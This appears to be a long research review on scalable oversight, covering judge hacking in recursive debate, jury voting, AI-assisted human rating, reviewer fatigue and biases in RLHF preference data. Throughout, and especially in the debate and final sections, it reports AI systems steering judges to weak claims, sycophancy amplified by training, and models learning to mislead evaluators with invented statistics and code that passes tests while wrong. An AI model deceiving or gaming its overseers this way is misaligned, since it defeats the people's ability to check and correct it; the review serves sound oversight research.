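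In June 2026 Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata published *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions*. Recursive debates, like OpenAI's, end with the judge deciding a single small claim. As Carro and colleagues describe the paper's argument, judges who make systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so the relevant measure is judges' accuracy on the worst claims a debater can reach, not their average accuracy.

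Judges' average accuracy can be much higher than their accuracy against a liar who chooses which claim to debate. As a made-up example, suppose a large question breaks down into 100 small claims. Judges are right 95% of the time on 99 of them, but only 20% of the time on the last, which involves a common misunderstanding about probability. Their average accuracy is about 94%, which would look excellent in an experiment on randomly chosen claims. But if a liar can steer the debate to the misunderstood claim, the liar wins 80% of the time. None of the experiments with human judges would detect this, because in all of them the experimenters chose the question.

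UK AISI points out that developers can always run their trained debaters to see which questions the debaters bring to the judge, even if they don't know which questions people get wrong. The developers could then have larger expert teams check a sample of those questions. If the debaters had learned to steer towards the misunderstood claim, it would appear in the sample repeatedly. This check works only if the experts don't share the misunderstanding.

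### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that juries might reduce the risk, provided the jurors are diverse. The usual argument for juries is Condorcet's theorem, by which a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges vote independently and each is right more than 50% of the time. This holds even for a very small jury.

With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%, of the time, because any of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 6.4% plus 28.8%, or 35.2%, of the time.

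The theorem assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, which isn't true if they share biases. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on two thirds of all claims and 40% of the time on the remaining third, where a bias misleads them. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. If all the judges share the same bias, it misleads them all on the same third of the claims. But if three judges have different biases that each affect a different third, only one judge is misled on any given claim, and the other two can outvote that judge.

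| Who decides | Accuracy over all claims | Accuracy on the worst claims |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 40% |
| Three judges with the same bias | 64% | 35% |
| 101 judges with the same bias | 67% | 2% |
| Three judges with different biases | 66% | 66% |

A jury of 101 judges with a shared bias reaches only 67% accuracy, compared with 98% for independent judges, because extra judges make the jury more likely to be wrong on the misleading third. The three kinds of jury have nearly the same overall accuracy, so an ordinary experiment would hardly distinguish them. But a liar who can choose the claim can exploit a large jury with a shared bias much more easily than a single judge, while three people with different biases leave no especially weak claim to target.

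Real juries will fall between these extremes, and juries of AI models seem to be closer to the worse one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-member jury of small AI models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the most accurate models made mostly the same mistakes.

The best evidence on human judges comes from Carro and colleagues, who also begin to answer several of the questions in UK AISI's agenda about pooling raters, weighting them by confidence and letting them talk. They grouped the answers that people had given before and after reading debates and calculated how each group would have voted, without running a separate voting experiment. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident people more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

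These gains of nearly 20 points are larger than the gain for individuals, as Condorcet's theorem would lead us to expect. The people in these groups went from being right about 47% of the time to about 61%. At those rates, the theorem implies that a majority vote of three independent judges would go from being right 46% of the time to 66%. Voting exaggerates the voters' advantage or disadvantage, so a change from just below half to well above half looks bigger. After the debates, a simple majority was only about two points more accurate than the average individual.

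The case for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker. The percentages imply about 72 groups, so the weighted vote got about 47 of them right and the simple vote about 45. The idea remains plausible because confident verdicts were more often right, but it would reward debaters more for making a few jurors certain than for making many slightly inclined to agree. It seems quite possible that debaters could do this, since consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate in experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues.

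Discussing the question after the debate didn't help. Groups of two to four people discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other participants discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that everyone in a group had just read the same debate and knew little else about the subject, so they had almost nothing new to tell each other. A jury whose members had each read different evidence, or had different expertise, might gain more from discussion.

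No experiment has yet tested a human jury against debaters trying to exploit it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results measure average accuracy, not the worst case. The detective stories give some idea of what could happen. In an evenly balanced case, rhetoric brought the altered side's share of individual verdicts to about 59%. If everyone were equally susceptible and judged independently, a jury of three would choose the altered side 63% of the time, and a jury of 101 would do so about 96% of the time. A jury would weaken the effect only if the speeches that persuade some members put others off.

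## Experiments in which people rate AI work with AI help

Raters can get assistance from a single AI instead of hearing a debate. The AI might look up facts, explain its reasoning or suggest an answer before the rater decides. With routing, the rater and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer is used. A simple rule is to use the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the rater's answer when it isn't.

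Both methods aim at complementarity, which Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define as people and AI together outperforming either people alone or AI alone. An assistant can help raters without meeting this standard. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time alone and 85% of the time with an assistant, but the assistant would be right 88% of the time by itself. The assistant has helped the raters, but a developer who only wants accurate ratings would do better without them.

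### Early success with a weak assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested assistance with a design called sandwiching. The experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants do the task with the model's help, without consulting an expert, and the experimenters then judge the results against the experts' answers. The participants are in roughly the position everyone would be in with an AI that knows more than any expert, except that experts can still check their work.

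Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with known answers. Five people answered exam questions from many subjects, and another five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Both groups could chat with a language model that often got the answers wrong.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
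| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tasks. They did this by finding ways to check its answers. Some asked it for a quotation from the story and then searched the text for it. Others asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the responses were consistent. They learned to trust the model on historical facts but not on arithmetic.

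The sample was tiny, and Bowman and colleagues dropped the best performer from each group because those two people beat the model without help. This makes sense in a test of people who know less than the model, but it removes the participants the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which they would not have in the situation the experiment represents. They became overconfident as well. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer was at its maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

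### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

Complementarity is harder to achieve when the AI is much better than the raters. In *Human-AI complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check single sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini gave to real users, such as a sentence stating that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this fifty times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

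The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and majorities of raters were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because an 11-point advantage on 15% of the sentences adds only about 1.6 points overall. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured it.

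They then tried nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences, with a separate group of about 70 people for each. The fact-checker was less accurate than the raters on these sentences, so its help could easily have made the raters less accurate. The only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy was a set of search results and the quotes the fact-checker had picked out, which raised individual raters from 67.3% to 73.3%.

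The reason is that the effect of the help depended on whether the fact-checker had reached the right verdict. On sentences it got right, raters who saw the search results and quotes were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without help. On sentences it got wrong, the help made little difference (64% compared with 62%). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's explanation and verdict were right 86% of the time when it was right. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right roughly 45% of the time when it was wrong. Accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

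Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no explanation, also led to over-reliance. A confidence score or a fluent explanation may give raters a reason to stop checking. Showing only the verdict didn't significantly reduce raters' accuracy when the fact-checker was wrong, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a reduction.

Search results alone caused no over-reliance, which isn't surprising because they contain no verdict to defer to. They didn't help either, and raters may have ignored them. Picking out the relevant quotes seems to have saved raters some searching while leaving the judgement to them. Showing two full explanations for opposite verdicts, a very short form of debate, also avoided over-reliance but gave the lowest accuracy. Raters had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, and the fact-checker had no training in arguing for both sides.

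In a later round, Jain and colleagues combined routing with the search results and quotes, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the final round, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. In that round, the quotes made no significant difference to accuracy, and the explanation, verdict and confidence together made raters significantly less accurate than having no help. A company that tests its rating tools only on new recruits could therefore give experienced raters a tool that makes them less accurate.

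### Smaller gains on a wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suits this approach because people can look things up and the fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried nine sets of questions, including science problems, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the main test questions, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the model alone out of 952. The study had almost no chance of detecting a gain that small.

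The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain from using the raters' answers in place of the AI's. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the AI was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17 points on questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5 points on questions it got wrong. The help did not make raters worse on the AI's mistakes, so this is a milder problem than the over-reliance in the fact-checking study. But it mostly led raters to agree with the AI when it was right, which adds little to what the AI could do alone.

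Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into smaller ones and ask people only about the parts it was unsure of. This seemed to help with reading long stories but not with detecting deception. If the assistant in a conversation was giving gardening advice, the AI asked people about gardening and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI left out the important question when it split up the judgement, and other kinds of scalable oversight that work this way could have the same problem.

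### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues focused on tasks related to safety. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and whether an agent was secretly doing something harmful. For each of the 3,957 questions, the team collected answers from three people without help and three people with each of two kinds of help, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

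Opportunity is the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong. Risk is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. The figures below compare people working without help with Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% (risk) | 65.3% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% (opportunity) | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

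Suppose a developer starts with the AI's answers, which are right 65.3% of the time. Replacing all of them with people's answers would gain the 12.7% that only people get right and lose the 15.5% that only the AI gets right, leaving 62.5%. A perfect routing rule would switch to people only on the 12.7% and reach 78.0%. Real rules fall somewhere in between. A rule that switched to people on half of the 12.7% and a quarter of the 15.5% would score 65.3 + 6.4 − 3.9, or about 67.8%.

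People were slightly less accurate than either Sonnet or Google's Gemini. But pairing either model with people worked better than pairing the two models with each other, because the models made more of the same mistakes. With perfect routing, the two models together would have reached 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people. So a developer can't tell whether human raters are still useful just by checking whether the AI scores higher.

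The 78.0% is a very generous estimate of what is achievable, though. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but no rule for choosing between their answers could do better than 50%. Many of the questions in the study had only two possible answers, so some of the apparent room for improvement must come from people guessing correctly where the AI was wrong. Some may also come from doubtful answer keys. In one set of questions, the answer counted as right was whichever reply the original user had preferred, and raters couldn't see the earlier conversation that might have explained the preference.

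The 12.7% isn't typical of AI work in general either. Shi and colleagues excluded tasks on which AI was already close to perfect, since nobody can improve much on those.

### Help that removes useful disagreement

One kind of help showed raters Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. Neither changed overall accuracy much. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the question split into parts.

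These averages combine a large fall in accuracy on questions the models got wrong with a rise on questions they got right. On questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the three answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the parts. With the three answers, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7% of all questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 72% instead of 78%.

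One of the deception questions shows how this can happen. A user asks a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fits the user's demographic group, and the chatbot picks "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is a man. The user then asks about their own gender, and the chatbot replies that it has no information about it. The answer key marks the reply as deceptive because it denies the guess behind the earlier answer. All three raters who worked without help agreed with the key. Sonnet's suggestions included the right answer, but also a plausible argument that the chatbot was telling the truth because it didn't know the user's gender. Two of the three raters who saw the suggestions chose the wrong answer.

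Offering alternatives was supposed to prevent this, but it mostly didn't. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have written more convincing reasons for the answers it preferred. Gemini's method often left raters nothing to fill in. On questions about different cultures, 86.5% of sessions had no blank parts, so raters were mostly reviewing the AI's work.

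Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, because they may not have assigned raters at random. But the raters who got help did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, and if they had just been less able, they would probably have done worse on all the questions. The AI's influence explains that pattern more naturally, and the fact-checking study found the same pattern for verdicts with explanations. The size of the influence is less certain, because Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when they answered some of the factual questions themselves but not when they helped raters. Part of the harm may therefore have come from unusually poor help.

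### Why routing gained so little

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, routing questions between them was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the better of the two. Routing did help in some combinations, such as pairing Sonnet with unaided people, which raised accuracy across all the test questions from 67.0% to about 68%. Perfect routing would have reached 79%.

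Sending people the questions on which an AI is unsure may not help, because those questions may be just as hard for people. Sonnet answered each question five times. Where its answers were split, people won 33 disagreements with it and lost 17 on cultural questions, but won 11 and lost 17 on reasoning puzzles. A rule that always sends the AI's uncertain answers to people would therefore help on cultural questions and hurt on reasoning puzzles.

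The AI can also be consistently wrong. On 39 questions about instructions that the household robot should have refused, people answered correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer. Similarly, the fact-checking study's figures imply that the fact-checker made about 111 mistakes on the 280 sentences it was unsure about and about 125 on the sentences it was confident about, which the routing rule never sent to anyone.

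Shi and colleagues tested a rule that chose between people and AI by the type of question instead. An AI model made the choice using the strengths that Xu and colleagues had identified, such as people's ability to spot social manipulation. On average, this did no better than using the AI alone. The strengths people showed on one set of tasks apparently didn't carry over well to another.

Jain worked on all three of these studies, so they are not fully independent. But in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026), a separate team, also describe people as routinely failing to achieve these gains even when models give them useful information.

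### Rare failures and tired reviewers

Raters in Shi and colleagues' study had good reason to stay alert, because the AI was wrong on about a third of the questions. People who review a working system usually see far fewer failures. If 5 out of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the harmful outputs.

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, suggests that the reviewer will also get worse at noticing those five. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes findings that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and as the watch goes on. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers also caught the dangerous command less often as a session went on.

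People can also miss errors when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made an error that caused a visible failure, and sometimes made one that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent errors while feeling highly confident. Many were still checking, but they ran general checks that couldn't reveal the error, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Telling such people to concentrate harder might not help much, because they also need to know what to test.

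Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI makes people worse at it. Constant requests for approval tire them within a session. Over months, they lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the AI now does the work that kept those skills sharp. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: as an automated system improves, its operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

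Training could also make the problem worse. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, and a developer treats every approval as a sign of good work, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers will then find it even harder to notice problems. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not observed it in a training run. Their evidence for long-term loss of skill is also weaker than the evidence for lapses within a session, since much of it comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

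Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The most optimistic is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent acts, and people have to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The fact-checking raters got much better with practice, which partly supports the objection. But they improved by checking sentences themselves, the kind of practice Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose.

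Another objection is that better explanations and records of what an agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired reviewer won't read the explanations closely, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The fact-checking results support their concerns about explanations. The success of the selected quotes suggests that some tools do help, although no tool makes up for a shift that is too long.

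The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on human preferences can't fix the problem if those preferences come from the tired reviewers. This reply is weaker if AI models can do the judging.

### Designing rating work

A developer who tests a new rating tool should look separately at the questions the AI gets wrong. Shi and colleagues' three-answer tool lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but removed nearly half of people's useful corrections, so a company that tracked only average accuracy would hardly have noticed the loss. Measuring that loss requires questions with known answers.

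Raters could also record their own answer before they see the AI's, as both Shi and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A routing rule could then use that independent judgement even if the rater later changed their mind. This would take longer, and neither team tested it. On current evidence, relevant quotes are the safest thing to show a rater before that first answer, at least for factual questions.

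People should check the AI's doubtful answers and a random sample of its confident ones, since confident mistakes would otherwise go unchecked. Checking 5% of the confident answers won't catch most of the mistakes, but it will show roughly how common they are and whether they share a pattern.

How much work this leaves for people depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. A developer might do well to pick the system that needs less review, even if it is slightly less accurate on its own, because reviewers could then spend more time on each case.

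When failures are rare, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work. If a reviewer catches only 6 of 20, they are probably missing most of the real errors too, and the company can arrange a break or a change of task. Planting errors also gives reviewers more to find, which should help them stay alert. The planted errors have to resemble real failures. If they are too obvious, the company will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

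Rating firms could also use planted errors to pay for accuracy instead of speed. Jain and colleagues offered some raters without AI help a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%.

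## What real feedback data reveal about the people who gave it

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and usually knew the answers. Developers have also collected large numbers of ordinary judgements to train their models, and some of these collections are public. They record which reply each rater chose, so researchers can look for what the chosen replies have in common, although nobody assembled the collections to study the raters.

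### The standard model of a preference

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score, *s*, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers train a reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

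The formula has no term for truth. Suppose someone writes that they are taking leftover antibiotics for a cold and asks how many days to continue. Reply A explains that antibiotics don't work on colds. Reply B agrees with the plan and suggests five days. Raters notice some of what is wrong with B, so its quality score is 0.3 lower than A's, and on quality alone it would win 43% of comparisons. But B gains 0.5 from sounding agreeable, which puts its total 0.2 above A's, so it wins about 55%. A reward model that fits these choices will score B above A, and training will favour agreeableness.

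*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training can also turn a slight bias into a strong one. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often, it will give B 55% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 5 and 88% when β is 10. The result also depends on how common B was before training. If B made up only 1% of replies, a β of 5 would raise it to just under 3%.

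Agreeable replies can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correcting ones. Suppose raters compare ten pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting reply. In nine pairs the agreeing reply wins 55% of the time, a lead of 0.2 in log-odds. In the tenth it is blatantly wrong and wins only 10% of the time, a deficit of 2.2. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction overall. Raters who firmly reject the worst flattery can therefore offset many mild mistakes.

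### Random errors and shared errors

Raters also make careless mistakes. If they judged the antibiotics replies on quality alone but chose at random a fifth of the time, B would win 44% of comparisons instead of 43%. With enough comparisons, the reward model would still rank A first.

More data doesn't help when raters share a liking for agreeable replies. Suppose they prefer an agreeable reply, B, to a better one, A, 55% of the time. In a sample of 100 comparisons, B's share of wins will usually fall within ten points of 55%, so A might win by chance. In a sample of 10,000, it will usually fall within one point, and the reward model will learn the wrong ranking. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proves a more general result for an idealised case. If people's judgements convey only a limited amount of information about what they want, adding labels can't reduce the error below a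 certain level.

Raters can share an error without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose work is stressful or distressing. The effects of stress average out if they differ from rater to rater, but not if stress makes most raters favour, say, emotionally intense replies. This is a hypothesis, and it can hardly be tested with existing data, which rarely include a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

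Research on judgement helps to separate raters' random errors from the ones they share. Some biases depend on how replies are presented. Raters may prefer the reply that comes first, and a poor third option or a number they have just seen (anchoring) can affect their choice. Developers can turn these biases into random error by shuffling the order and mix of replies. If every rater sees the same arrangement, the bias stays in the data.

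Shuffling can't remove a bias towards a feature of the reply itself, such as length or tone. It also can't undo satisficing, which means stopping once something looks good enough. Raters who stop early will tend to miss the same errors, the ones that take longest to find. Training on their ratings then doesn't penalise those errors, and may favour replies that hide them.

Many classic findings about context and anchoring come from choices between simple options such as gambles. If one gamble has a smaller prize and a lower chance of winning than another, anyone can see that it is worse. But two long replies differ in dozens of ways, and a rater may not notice that a third is an inferior copy of one of them, so a poor third option could have less effect on choices between texts. Satisficing is probably stronger, since there is more to read and checking takes longer.

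In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to much the same request in different technical language. Among pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, but there were only three such pairs.

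The scores for the greeting are probably noise from someone with no real opinion about it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and they should mostly average out. Sensitivity to wording averages out only if raters react to the wording in different ways.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

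Developers could instead try to correct for bias during training, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes. This assumes that people have true preferences that their biased choices hide. Sugden's objection to the "inner rational agent" applies to that assumption, at least where no fact settles which reply is better.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between pairs of replies. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used these labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. The predictions were right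 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same collection.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry formula, moving from 50% to 56% requires a bonus of about 0.24, roughly half the bonus in the antibiotics example. With that smaller bonus, the bad reply in the example would win only 48.5% of comparisons. An average bias of this size does the most damage when raters see little difference in quality, as they often do on hard questions.

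Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and had people choose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and one that convincingly agreed. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest ones, the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because each agreeing reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

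Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade both how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three collections of feedback. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose replies as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users comparing two models, and Community Alignment uses raters in five countries to study differing values.

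| Collection | Chosen reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable reply won by more than 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

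The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable reply won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Grading errors could affect the smaller margins, though the grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test examples. These three collections do not support the general claim that human raters like flattery.

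If agreeing replies win approval mostly because users are usually right, that approval is reasonable, but a reward model trained on it may still learn that agreement is good in itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model to test it. Shapira and colleagues examined existing reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

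Models newer than those of 2023 are still sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which seven model families went along with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Models that do object may bury the objection in praise, according to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026).

Raters are not responsible for all sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in a Claude model before reinforcement learning began, and further training increased some forms of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models just by placing a paragraph about the user before the question.

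### Length and confident tone

Raters tend to choose longer replies. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the chosen replies were generally longer in 14 widely used preference datasets. Training then exaggerates the difference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

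It is harder to say how much of the preference for longer replies is a mistake. A longer reply may contain a step that the shorter one left out, or it may repeat itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether an ideal rater would be indifferent to length. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) treats the preference as a bias and describes balancing the training comparisons according to the difference in length.

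Completely removing the effect of length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two such corrections each made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper itself argues that correcting one bias can push training towards another. For example, a model that can no longer gain approval by writing more might learn to sound more certain.

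A confident tone does seem to affect raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing raters the instruction. They asked raters whether each reply contained factual errors, and checked a sample themselves. Raters missed more errors when the reply was assertive. Because the experiment varied tone on purpose, it is better evidence of cause than a pattern in existing data, though it is imperfect because the cautious replies also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

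They also found a strong correlation (0.68) between how assertive a reply seemed and how highly raters scored its quality. This could be because confidence impresses raters or because good replies come across as confident.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a reply that a model had written to a different question. Raters scored it lower than the other reply more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of the reply had apparently affected how they judged its factuality.

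### More approval without more correct answers

A small bias in the data matters more if a model can learn to exploit it during training. The debate experiments largely did not test whether this happens. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with ordinary RLHF methods and had people judge the models' answers before and after that training.

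One task was to answer questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on human judgements of similar answers. They hired 35 people, who read the model's argument and then had three minutes, with access to the full passage, to decide which of two answers was right. The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

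The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

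Approval of the models' answers rose steadily during training in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct afterwards.

The trained models made better cases for wrong answers. On the reading questions they invented statistics, picked out misleading passages, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

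Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't stopped trying. Error rates rose for most participants, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

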